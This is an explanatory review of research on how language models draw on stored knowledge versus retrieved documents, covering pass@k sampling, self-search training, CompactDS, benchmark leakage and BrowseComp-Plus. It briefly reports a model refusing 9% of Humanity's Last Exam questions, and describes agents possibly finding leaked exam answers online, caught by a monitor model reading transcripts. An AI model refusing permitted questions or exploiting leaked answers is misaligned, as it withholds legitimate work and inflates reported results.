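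Suppose a model answers a question 10 times and is right twice. There are 120 possible groups of three answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so the question's pass@3 score is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. If the model gets a second question wrong every time, that question scores 0, and pass@3 for the two questions is their average, 0.27. At k = 10, the first question would score 1, even though eight of the ten answers were wrong.

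Scores rose steeply with the number of samples. These are averages over the study's question sets, in per cent:

| Model | 1 sample | 32 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.5 | 41.2 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35.2 | 59.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.6 | 44.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.4 | 49.0 | 60.8 |

Llama-3.1-8B reached 87.2% with 1,024 samples on Bamboogle, a small set of questions that each combine two facts. That was about two and a half times its score with one sample. On TriviaQA it reached 81.2%, and the 70-billion-parameter version reached 81.4%. Fan and colleagues conclude that models hold a lot of world knowledge that repeated sampling can bring out.

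The near tie on TriviaQA might mean that the smaller model stores almost as much trivia as the larger one and recalls it less reliably. That would be surprising, because larger Gemma models had far fewer encoding failures on WikiProfile, although trivia questions tend to be about better-known subjects. Luck might also explain part of the near tie.

With this many attempts, a model can often reach the right answer by guessing. One of the study's questions asks who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded, and the answer is James Madison. Only 45 people have held the office, so a model that knew nothing about Citibank and named presidents at random would have an 89% chance of naming Madison at least once in 100 attempts (1 − (44/45)^100). In 1,024 attempts it would be practically certain to. Real samples cluster around a few answers, so guessing succeeds less often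 than this calculation suggests. But many questions in these sets also have a small range of possible answers, because they ask for a country, a year, or a yes or no.

Unusual answers are much harder to guess by chance. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues asked for spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and on 56% of the questions all 1,000 samples were wrong. Getting an obscure name right is therefore decent evidence that the model stores something relevant. Pass@k gives it the same credit as naming the right president, which isn't good evidence of stored knowledge.

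Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the samples, would help if models usually favoured the right answer. Fan and colleagues found that its accuracy improved only marginally as they added samples, because the same wrong answers recurred. The right answer was often among the samples without being the most common one, and a user without an answer key could not have identified it. This doesn't prove that the fact was missing from the weights, since Yang and colleagues could train models to give such rare right answers more often, but it does mean that pass@1,024 is better read as an upper limit on what self-search can produce than as a count of what a model knows.

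A model can give a correct answer with an entirely wrong account of how it got there. Fan and colleagues also trained models on the test questions, without the answers, by rewarding agreement with the most common response. On BrowseComp, a set of deliberately hard web-search puzzles, one of these models correctly answered "76" to a long question about a footballer's league goals. But it credited the goals to Daniel Sturridge at Manchester City, where he scored far fewer.

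### Self-search against real search

Fan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to improve self-search and compared the results with Search-R1 and ZeroSearch, whose models could use Google during the test. The table gives the average percentage score on six question sets for the better of two versions of each method. In the last column, the self-search model received real search results in place of all those it would have written.

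| Model | SSRL, no search | Search-R1 | ZeroSearch | SSRL with real search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0 | 30.9 | 33.3 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 36.2 | 37.7 | 46.8 |

The two Llama models did slightly better from their weights alone than the rival agents did with Google. The Qwen models did clearly worse. Fan and colleagues take this to mean that Qwen is a poorer source of world knowledge than Llama, although it usually does better at mathematics.

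SSRL's lead on Llama also depends entirely on Bamboogle. On the other five sets, SSRL averages 40.9% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 41.3% for Search-R1 and 41.8% for ZeroSearch, and it also trails both with Llama-3.2-3B. The Bamboogle scores may not be comparable. SSRL's 54.4% corresponds to 68 of the set's 125 questions, but no whole number of right answers out of 125 gives ZeroSearch's 40.3%. That score does match 29 out of 72, so the rivals may have been tested on a smaller set. Overall, self-search roughly equals these agents on Llama and loses to them on Qwen.

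Even a rough tie is surprising, because the model reads no outside text. Some of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning in general, since Llama-3.1-8B rose from 25.0% to 38.6% when the researchers trained it to reason without writing any search results. The search results that the model writes also seem to matter. When a frozen copy of the original model wrote them during training, the final score was 22.4% instead of 43.1%. Training may therefore have improved how well the model recalls facts when it writes results, but the runs with the frozen copy also became unstable, which could account for much of the difference.

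Connecting the models to real search after training raised the scores of three of the four by 7 to 17 points. They had never seen a real search result in training, so the habit of breaking a question into queries carried over to real search. Llama-3.1-8B got worse, and its score fell as low as 35.5% when real results replaced at most three of the results it wrote itself. Fan and colleagues suggest that real results differ too much from the ones this model had learned to write.

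They also tried searching only when the model seemed unsure, meaning its word choices became less predictable as it wrote a query. This cut the number of searches by 20–42%. Scores improved or stayed within about a point for three models, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.4 points. So for many of these questions, a real search added little to what the model could write by itself.

The choice of questions favours that result. TriviaQA dates from 2017, HotpotQA from 2018 and Natural Questions from 2019, and the newest of the six sets are from 2022. Almost all the answers are in Wikipedia. The Llama 3 models came out in 2024, so their training data probably included the relevant articles, and perhaps some of the questions with their answers.

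A trained model that seems to need little search on one set of questions can fail almost completely without it on another. On a sample of 200 questions from SimpleQA, a harder benchmark from 2024, the four SSRL models scored between 2.7% and 7.0% from their weights and between 35% and 51% with real search. Better prompting or more samples might recover some of the missing facts from the weights, but for models of this size, search appears to have supplied most of them.

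### Does longer thinking help?

Fan and colleagues report that more thinking did not improve self-search. Qwen3 models did no better with thinking turned on than with it off when both used the same number of tokens. Adding "Wait, wait, wait" after the model's answer to prompt it to reconsider did not help either.

This seems to conflict with evidence from Gekhman and colleagues that thinking helps models recall facts, since their experiments included one of the same models, Qwen3-32B. Much of the conflict arises because the comparison here fixes the total number of tokens, while Gekhman and colleagues compared equal numbers of answers. With 10,000 tokens, a model can make 10 attempts of 1,000 tokens or 100 attempts of 100. Pass@k rises with the number of attempts, so long thinking has to improve each attempt a great deal to match the score from many short ones.

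The two groups also mean different things by turning thinking "off". In self-search, a model with thinking off still writes queries and paragraphs of related facts before it answers. In the other experiments, writing a similar list of facts gave much of the benefit of thinking. Fan and colleagues were therefore comparing long reasoning with short reasoning, and their result suggests that a short passage of relevant facts gives most of the gain. Similarly, Ma and Hewitt found that telling GPT-OSS-20B, which already reasons before it answers, to "think step-by-step" raised its recall score by only 1.1% on TriviaQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions.

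Thinking also cannot help much when the model cannot recall the needed fact. When asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*, Qwen3-32B reasoned at length about what the title might refer to, then chose the wrong director, Andrzej Munk. With thinking off, it immediately chose a different wrong director, Andrzej Wajda, and in both cases it also gave a name for the mother.

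### Training search agents in 2026

Later researchers kept simulated search but relied less on a model's memory for the content. *SearchGym* (2026) describes ZeroSearch-style simulation as often insufficient for long, complex tasks. It uses a closed collection of documents built from checked facts, so every training question has a findable answer.

A simulator can also shape how an agent searches. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the simulated search engine was designed to leave details out of its result summaries. Agents trained with it learned to open more full pages, going from 2.5 per task to 4.0. With a live search engine, the summaries were often enough, and agents trained with it dropped to 1.5 pages per task. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many items from the web, agents trained with the simulator scored 50.3% and those trained with the live engine scored 45.6%.

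Other work improved the search itself. In *Search-E1*, Liang, Ma and Chen (2026) had a model learn from its own best attempts. After each round of reinforcement learning, they took only the queries from an efficient successful attempt, not the documents or the answer, and trained the model to behave as if it had seen those queries. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2% on the seven sets that Jin and colleagues used, compared with 43.1% for Search-R1. Both systems retrieved three passages at a time from the 2018 Wikipedia, so Search-E1 made better use of much the same documents.

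*RING* (2026) returns to self-search and addresses invented results. The model first memorises a collection of documents. Reinforcement learning then rewards it both for answering correctly and for reproducing the relevant passage from memory, so a false "result" like the one about Dictyosperma would lower its reward.

*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates search skill from stored facts, by training models entirely in fictional worlds. A program generates short articles about invented people and asks questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?" The model has to search because no fact in its weights can help. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six benchmarks, five of them about the real world, from 25.5 to 48.4. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

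Kabra and colleagues also trained models on the same number of real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. For Qwen2.5-3B, training on real questions gave higher scores on three older Wikipedia test sets (56.7 against 52.2), while training on fictional ones gave higher scores on newer and harder sets. Two of the test sets contain the same questions, one with real names and the other with invented names, so memory can help only on the real version. Before this training, the model scored 8 points higher on the real version. The gap grew to 11 points after training on real questions and disappeared after training in the fictional worlds.

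Practice with invented names may explain part of that change. Still, the model's score on the real version almost doubled, from 17.7 to 34.6, even though the training contained no new facts about the real world. Some of the improvement researchers measure after search training therefore comes from getting better at finding and combining documents, and it would appear even if the model had stored none of the answers.

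## Retrieval on exams that test reasoning

Most of the questions in the previous section ask for a name, a year or a place. A mathematics or physics exam question can give every detail of the problem and still be hard, because the solver has to choose a method and carry it out. Until 2025, published tests suggested that retrieval helped little with such questions and sometimes made answers worse. Later results are better, mainly because researchers searched better documents.

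### The early negative results

BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022), in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, tested five systems that pair a retriever with a language model. Answering their questions requires combining several statements. One question asks what type of body Phobos is. The answer, a moon, follows from three statements: Phobos orbits Mars, Mars is a planet, and moons orbit planets. But a retriever that ranks statements by similarity to the question tends to pick the first, along with trivia about Phobos's name, and miss the other two, which don't mention Phobos.

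Even when the researchers told each retriever how many statements the answer required, the best retriever found only 47% of the right statements. The language models also caused errors, doing worse when they had to combine the required statements than when they could read the conclusion directly. The score of Google's Flan-T5 dropped by 28.6% with five retrieved statements.

Most of these models had around 250 million parameters, and larger ones did better. GPT-3.5 also improved when it could retrieve in several rounds, though an 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did not. The results are therefore better evidence about small models and similarity-based search than about retrieval in general.

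Liu, Lin and Liu (2024), in *How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?*, argued on theoretical grounds that retrieval helps reasoning, but only to a limited extent. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it produces each token. Liu and colleagues draw these steps as a tree that leads to the answer. A document that states the result of one step replaces that step and any earlier steps that fed only into it. In their illustration, three documents reduce a four-layer tree to two layers.

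They then ask whether these savings keep spreading down the tree. For a given layer, let p be the chance that a document covers a step, n the number of steps in the next layer up, and q the chance that a step does *not* feed a particular step in that next layer. The savings stall if

p < 1 − 1 / (qⁿ − ln qⁿ).

With n = 16 and q = 0.8, qⁿ is 0.028 and the right-hand side is 0.72, so documents would have to cover 72% of the steps in that layer to keep the savings growing. Liu and colleagues think this is unlikely for the later steps of a problem, because searches mostly return basic concepts. They conclude that retrieval lets a model solve only slightly deeper problems, unless it happens to find a document that leads straight to the answer.

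The limit applies to a single pass through the layers. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model that writes out its reasoning gets a new pass for every token, so it can reason much more deeply without any documents. Their argument fits models that answer immediately better than the reasoning models that became common soon afterwards.

### CompactDS

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, suspected that earlier studies had searched the wrong documents. Many had used only Wikipedia, which explains concepts but contains few worked problems. The alternative was an unfiltered copy of much of the web, which needed over 12 terabytes of memory to search quickly. The researchers built a collection called CompactDS.

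1. Gather text from twelve sources, including web pages, mathematics sites, academic papers, educational material, books, code and forums. Strict filtering cut the web pages from 894 billion words to 172 billion, and the whole collection has 380 billion.
2. Delete paragraphs that closely match a test question.
3. Split the rest into 1.9 billion passages of 256 words and encode each one as a vector.
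4. Search compressed copies of the vectors for up to 1,000 candidates. The full vectors would take up 5.4 terabytes of memory, and the compressed index needs less than half a terabyte.
5. Score the candidates again with a stronger encoder, whose uncompressed vectors sit on disk, and put the best three or ten passages in the prompt.

With ten passages, the second encoder raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU Pro from 50.1% to 53.1%, while rescoring with the first encoder made no real difference.

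The table shows scores without retrieval and with ten passages. MMLU Pro has ten-option questions from 14 disciplines, MATH has competition problems, and GPQA has science questions designed to be too hard for non-experts, even with web search.

| Model | MMLU Pro | MATH | GPQA physics | GPQA biology | GPQA chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.6 → 42.8 | 13.4 → 16.3 | 27.8 → 33.7 | 44.9 → 38.5 | 22.4 → 25.1 |
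| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.8 → 53.1 | 46.9 → 55.9 | 26.7 → 29.4 | 47.4 → 47.4 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.4 → 60.6 | 56.3 → 60.3 | 38.5 → 42.2 | 56.4 → 52.6 | 29.5 → 27.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.8 → 65.4 | 72.3 → 77.0 | 64.2 → 62.0 | 78.2 → 73.1 | 50.8 → 45.4 |

The gains on MMLU Pro and MATH are reliable because they rest on 1,400 and 700 questions, but the GPQA results are less reliable. With three passages instead of ten, Llama 3.1 8B reached 33.2% in physics but fell to 39.7% in biology. The biology scores are consistent with a set of 78 questions, so that drop amounts to six questions. Across all three subjects, ten passages gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama about 11 more right answers out of 448 and the 70-billion-parameter one about 18 fewer. Lyu and colleagues suggest that retrieval had less to add to the larger model because its step-by-step reasoning was already much stronger, though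 that would explain no gain better than a loss.

On MMLU Pro, the models answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. Thinking helps models recall stored facts, so a closed-book run with thinking might have narrowed the 13-point gap. The MATH comparison is fairer in this respect because the models wrote out their solutions both with and without documents, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama still gained 9 points.

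Retrieval raised the large Llama's scores by about half as many points as the small one's, but the large model also had fewer errors to correct. On MATH, retrieval reduced the number of errors by 17% for both models. On MMLU Pro, it reduced them by 22% for the small model and 18% for the large one. If the passages had mostly filled gaps in the small model's memory, one would expect the percentage reduction to shrink more with model size, unless the questions the large model still gets wrong depend on rarer knowledge.

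On MATH, retrieval raised Mistral's score by 3 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by 9. Both models read the same passages, because the search depends only on the question. Mistral started from 13.4%, and a model that weak at mathematics probably can't do much with a formula or a worked solution. On MMLU Pro, where a passage alone is more often enough to answer the question, Mistral gained almost as much as the others.

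A single round of retrieval from CompactDS also helped QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its score rose from 58.1% to 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts mostly got right and non-experts mostly got wrong, and from 91.0% to 93.2% on 500 problems from MATH. Each gain is about ten questions. Search-o1, an agent that runs the same model with repeated web searches, scored 63.6% on GPQA Diamond, one question more than the model got with a single round of retrieval.

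### What the passages contain

Lyu and colleagues tested which documents mattered by letting Llama 3.1 8B search one source at a time, with three passages and only the first stage of search. Searching the mathematics collection alone raised the MATH score from 46.9% to 52.7%, compared with 50.3% for the same search over all twelve sources. The score was 46.1% with Wikipedia text from 2018, the kind most earlier studies searched, and 44.7% with computer code. Educational material gave the best MMLU Pro score, 47.4%, but did not improve MATH. The benefit therefore comes from what the passages contain, since extra text on other subjects did not help and sometimes lowered scores.

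Removing one source at a time from the full collection also showed that the gain on MATH depended mostly on the mathematics text. Without it, the score fell from 50.3% to 47.7%, while removing any other single source changed the score by at most one point.

A mathematics page can help in several ways, and the passages that Lyu and colleagues print show three of them.

- It can give a formula. One MATH problem states that a cylinder has a volume of 60 cubic centimetres and asks for the volume of the sphere that fits exactly inside it. The retrieved page derives the rule that such a cylinder has 3/2 the volume of its sphere. The model still has to invert the rule and work out that 60 × 2/3 = 40.
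- It can solve a similar problem. A GPQA question asks for the ratio of hydrogen atoms in the second excited state to those in the ground state in the atmosphere of Sirius, at 10,000 kelvin. The search found a forum thread about the *first* excited state in a star at 8,000 kelvin, which uses the factor e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the energy gap, T the temperature and k a constant. Copying the thread's numbers would give the wrong answer. The model has to replace the gap of 10.2 electronvolts with 12.1, change the temperature, and calculate e^(−14.0), or about 8.1 × 10⁻⁷.
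- It can state the answer. An MMLU Pro question asks which task does not suit hash tables, a way of storing data for quick lookup. One passage explains that hashing is a poor choice for finding keys in a given range, and "range search" is the correct option.

In the first two cases, the page supplies a premise or a method and the model does the remaining reasoning. These cases are closer to eliciting than anything in the Wikipedia question sets, but it isn't clear whether the formulas were new to the model. The researchers built CompactDS to cover as broad a range of text as developers use for training, so Llama had probably seen the factor e^(−ΔE/kT) many times. Asking the model to state each formula without showing it the problem would help show whether the page supplied the formula or only helped the model recall it.

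The examples also don't show how often each kind of help occurs. Some retrieved pages are useless. For a question about a boy named Michael who rolls three dice, the first-stage search returned an exercise in which the sum of two dice decides whether Carmen or her brother Michael gets the car.

### Adding worked applications

If a solved problem helps more than the rule alone, then retrieving both should work better than retrieving only the rule. In *RAG+*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this by pairing each item in a knowledge base with an example of its use. When a search finds a theorem or a statute, the program also fetches the example and puts both in the prompt. The researchers mostly matched theorems to real problems for mathematics, and had a language model write the examples for law and medicine.

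On the mathematics test, retrieving knowledge raised the scores of seven models by an average of 2.8 points, and adding worked applications raised them by another 2.1. The second gain ranged from 0.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 4.9 for GLM4-9B. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B had to find a polynomial through four points. Given only the retrieved knowledge, it chose a valid method but made algebra mistakes and picked the wrong option. When it was also given a worked application, it used a method with simpler steps, found that the four points lie on a straight line, and got the right answer. A single case could be luck, but it shows how a model can have a correct method and still fail to carry it out.

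The most useful experiment separated the two ingredients. The task was to predict sentences in Chinese criminal cases, and the knowledge consisted of articles of the criminal code. The figures are percentages of correct predictions:

| Prompt contains | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | DS-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case only | 46.0 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| Case and applications | 65.0 | 76.5 | 84.5 |
| Case and statutes | 75.0 | 78.5 | 85.5 |
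| Case, statutes and applications | 76.5 | 82.5 | 85.5 |

Statutes helped more than applications at every size. For the smallest model, statutes added 29 points and applications then added only 1.5. Its main problem seems to have been not knowing the legal rule. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points from statutes and another 4 from applications, so it could use both. The largest model gained nothing from applications once it had the statutes.

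These differences are imprecise. Every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the test had 200 cases, so a difference of 4 points would be eight cases. The two ingredients also overlap, because an example that applies a statute usually shows what the statute requires. That may be why applications alone raised the smallest model's score by 19 points.

The medical results are harder to trust. Wang and colleagues generated the medical applications partly from MedQA, which also supplied the test questions, so some examples may closely resemble those questions. Even so, applications did not always help. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 59.2% with ordinary RAG to 57.6% with applications added.

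### Leaked questions and answers

A retrieved page may also help because it contains the exam question and its answer. Popular tests appear on study sites and in researchers' online files, and search engines find them easily. A gain from such a page is not evidence of how retrieval helps with new problems.

Lyu and colleagues measured this when they replaced CompactDS with Google Search. In their main runs they blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test sets, and deleted every paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. They also tried leaving the paragraphs in. The scores are for Llama 3.1 8B:

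| Test | No retrieval | Google, filtered | Google, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 42.8 | 46.4 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 31.9 | 33.3 |

On MMLU Pro, searching Google seemed to add 6.6 points, but 3.6 of them disappeared when the filter removed paragraphs that repeated part of the question. On MMLU, an older and easier exam, 2.6 of 4.2 points disappeared, and on GPQA 1.4 of 3.4. So on two of the three tests, more than half of the apparent benefit of web search came from those paragraphs. The filter is crude, because it deletes harmless paragraphs that share a stock phrase with the question and keeps a solution that is in a separate paragraph below the copied question.

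CompactDS averaged 55.1% across all the exams, against 51.3% for filtered Google. But the CompactDS filter was much more lenient, deleting a paragraph only if its overlap with the question was above 70%. The overlap is the number of 13-word sequences the two share, divided by the number of different 13-word sequences in both together. For example, a 40-word question has 28 such sequences and a 100-word paragraph has 88. If the paragraph contains the whole question followed by its solution, the overlap is 28/88, or 32%, and the filter keeps the paragraph.

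Some of the gain from CompactDS could therefore come from leaks. Leaks are unlikely to explain most of it, because CompactDS reached 53.1% on MMLU Pro while Google, even without a filter, reached only 46.4%. Lyu and colleagues also compared eight of the sources before and after filtering. Deleting the near-copies lowered scores slightly on MMLU and MMLU Pro, but raised them slightly on GPQA and clearly on MATH. Lyu and colleagues suspect that repeated text disrupted the model's step-by-step reasoning. This comparison covers only the paragraphs that the lenient filter caught, so it can't rule out help from those it missed. Running CompactDS with the strict filter would show whether they helped.

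Google's lower score also has other causes. The search returned at most ten pages per question, and many of those blocked automated access. With the stronger QwQ-32B, the two sources tied on GPQA Diamond at 63.1%, and Google led on the MATH subset, 94.0% to 93.2%.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Models now score close to the maximum on some of these tests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves only about 12 of the 198 answers for any aid to correct. Developers now also report results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge.

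Anthropic tested one of its own strong models, Claude Mythos Preview, with and without tools. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises the tests, the model scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% with tools. If the test covered every question, the tools added a net 200 or so right answers and reduced errors by 18%.

"Tools" here covers much more than search. The model could search the web, open pages, and write and run code. It could also work through as many as 3 million tokens, compressing its notes every 50,000. Code can do a calculation without any outside fact, and a longer session gives the model more chances to recall what it stores. Search may account for only part of the 7.9 points, and the two scores aren't enough to determine how large that part is.

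A search agent can look up the exam itself, so Anthropic blocked known sites that discuss it, for both searching and opening pages. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then read every transcript and flagged answers that seemed to come from such sources, and the testers marked confirmed cases as wrong. Marking them wrong could slightly understate the benefit of tools, since the tested model might have answered some of those questions correctly anyway. Answers found on sites that Anthropic had not blocked and Claude Opus 4.6 did not recognise would raise the score with tools. The score without tools can also be too high if the training data contained discussions of the questions.

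Without tools, newer models do slightly better than older ones. Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reproduces Anthropic's figure of 59.0% for those two models, 2.2 points above Mythos Preview.

Scores for the same model can differ by more than that between testers. DeepLearning.AI reports in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Fable 5 at 53%, and that the model refused to answer 9% of the questions. If the refusals counted as wrong, Fable 5 was right on about 58% of the questions it answered, close to Anthropic's 59.0%. Refusals alone may have lowered Fable 5's score by almost as much as tools raised Mythos Preview's.

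## What happens when a model is handed the right documents

A model's score with tools on an exam like Humanity's Last Exam depends on which pages it finds and how well it uses them. Researchers can separate these two factors by giving the model the right documents directly. Two benchmarks that do this give very different results. On one, which uses hard web questions, a model that usually failed when it had to search answered nearly every question correctly once it had the documents. On the other, which uses problems in theoretical science, the right documents raised scores only modestly, and adding a few irrelevant ones lowered most models' scores below what they got with no documents.

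### Hard web questions with a fixed collection

BrowseComp contains 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. One asks for the bird of a state described only by clues such as population growth of 2.1%, the year the governor married, and a border with a region of a neighbouring country. The answer is the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. Agents normally answer these questions on the live web, where pages change and researchers cannot see how the search engine ranks them. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaced the web with a fixed collection of documents, built in four steps.

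1. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question together with its answer, and asked it to find web pages that support every clue.
2. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 produced no usable evidence and 137 for which they could not download every page.
3. Fourteen students checked that the pages supported each clue and were enough to answer the question, and looked for more pages if they weren't. Of the 1,005 remaining questions, 830 passed.
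4. To add distractors, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and put the Google results for those queries into the collection.

The collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 "gold" documents that contain the answer. Some gold documents only imply the answer, for example by listing publications that the reader has to count.

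In the main test, each search returns five documents and shows the model the first 512 tokens of each. In the oracle test, the model gets all the evidence documents for a question and does not search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The trained encoder is Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

| Model | Searches with BM25 | Searches with a trained encoder | Given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
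| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 93.5 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 scored 79 points higher with the evidence documents than with keyword search, even though it is not trained to reason at length. The students reviewed the roughly 54 questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the documents were enough to answer them. On 50 questions, the documents were too long for Qwen3-32B's prompt. It answered about 89% of the rest correctly.

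The two models therefore score similarly when they only have to read, but GPT-4.1 scores more than three times as high as Qwen3-32B when both have to search with the better retriever. Much of that difference comes from how often they search. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, despite instructions to use the tool, while GPT-4.1 averaged about nine.

The oracle scores are probably higher than they would be on all of BrowseComp, because Chen and colleagues kept a question only if people could answer it from the collected pages. This removed questions whose evidence was incomplete or hard to interpret.

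### The text supplies the answer

These models can answer very few of the questions from memory. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested Tongyi-DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model trained for long searches. It answered 4.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without tools and 80.1% with a good search system.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six openly available models with the same retriever and recorded which documents each model's searches returned. On the 366 questions where some agents found a gold document and others did not, agents that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. Some of the gap may arise because stronger agents are better at both finding and reading documents. But the agents without a gold document would have got more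 than 2.2% right if the answers had been easy to recall.

This is some of the clearest evidence that documents can supply knowledge, but it does not show that every fact in them was new to the model. Most capable models can probably name Idaho's state bird if asked directly. They are unlikely to be able to identify, without documents, which state had 2.1% growth and a governor who married in a certain year. On that question, the documents supply the name of the state, and the model may already store the name of the bird. Asking about each clue separately would show how many of the individual facts a model can recall on its own.

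### What the model contributes to the search

A retriever can't find most of this evidence from the question alone. When Chen and colleagues entered each full question into BM25, the top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents. Using the same retriever on the same collection, GPT-5 found 61.7%. It made about 23 searches with five results each, so it saw at most about 116 documents per question. Because the number of results was also nearly the same, almost all of the improvement came from the queries GPT-5 wrote, including those that used names from earlier results.

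Reasoning helps a model write these queries. With the trained encoder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made 2.2 searches per question and scored 24.9% at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 18.4 searches and 42.9% at its highest.

Across models, the number of searches matters less than what the models search for. In the tests by Liu, Mao and colleagues, the best agent, GLM 5.1, found 79% of the gold documents with a median of 14 searches and scored 74.1%. The weakest, gpt-oss-120b, found 52% with a median of 33 searches and scored 38.0%. Agents usually found their evidence early. Attempts that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, mostly because the agent kept searching without finding anything new.

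On the Idaho question, an agent running Kimi K2.6 went through American states and their capitals, checked the clues against each one, and reached Idaho after 37 searches. An agent running GLM 5.1 took the clue about the border to mean that the state could be in another country. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the clues that did not fit, and gave the wrong answer, "Himalayan monal", after 38 searches.

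Kimi's list of states and capitals presumably came from its weights, so it needed stored knowledge to find the document that supplied the rest. Liu, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot separate skill at searching from knowledge of where to look. The low closed-book score therefore understates how much stored knowledge contributes to the final answer.

Agents also differ in how readily they give up a bad guess. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026), GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% with the same search tools. On questions that only GPT-5.5 got right, it tended to return to the original clues when a candidate answer did not fit, while Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the same weak candidate.

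### How far search has caught up

Part of the original gap between searching and reading came from badly configured search. BM25 has two settings that control how much repeated words count and how much it penalises long documents. The usual values suit short passages, but the documents in this collection average more than 5,000 words. In a test with GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, Hsu and colleagues raised accuracy from 64% to 82% by changing both settings.

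By late 2026, an agent that had to search for the documents could score as well as GPT-4.1 had when given them. Vuong and colleagues built a system that finds whole passages but shows the agent only the most relevant lines, and lets it ask for the surrounding text. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with this system, though a different model had graded the answers in the 2025 oracle test. With two other search systems that used the same index of passages, GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% and 91.5%, so how a system presents its results also matters.

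The small collection makes this easier than searching the web. With 830 questions and about six evidence documents for each, up to 5% of the collection is evidence for some question. Vuong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on larger collections. It correctly answered 51.3% of 232 similar questions when searching 6 million Wikipedia articles, and 68.4% of 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions when searching 553 million web documents. The drop is hard to measure exactly because the second figure is only 39 correct answers and neither set has the same mix of questions as the full benchmark. Still, finding the evidence in a large collection is clearly difficult.

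Distractors make the evidence harder to find. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the files directly with command-line tools, without a retriever. It scored 80.0% on the full benchmark, up from 69.0% with a retriever. The researchers then tested it on 100 of the questions while adding unrelated web pages to the collection. Doubling the collection to 200,000 documents lowered accuracy by 13.6 points and more than doubled the number of tool calls. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. The evidence was still in the collection, but the agent had to get through more text to reach it.

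### Documents that agents find but do not use

Agents also get questions wrong after finding the evidence. In the tests by Liu, Mao and colleagues, between 36% and 52% of each agent's errors came after its searches had returned at least one gold document. Li and colleagues found something similar. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 176 questions correctly only when it searched the files directly. When it used the retriever instead, its results included every gold document for 59 of these questions, some of them for 83, and none for 34.

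A search can find the right document without the model seeing the answer in it. The standard set-up shows only the opening of each result, and for 13.5% of questions the answer does not appear in the opening of any gold document. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its score with the trained encoder rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. Hsu and colleagues' system keeps a list of up to 1,000 results for each search and shows the agent a few at a time. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, these lists contained 94% of the gold documents, but the model saw excerpts from only 73% and opened or cited 56%.

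When Liu, Mao and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the evidence documents, it answered 87.5% of the questions, so reading does not seem to be the main obstacle. The extra pages about other clues did not hurt its performance, since it answered 87.4% with only the gold documents. The agents in the study were newer, but they had to find the evidence in a prompt full of earlier results and their own reasoning. In most runs, search snippets alone made up at least two-thirds of the text.

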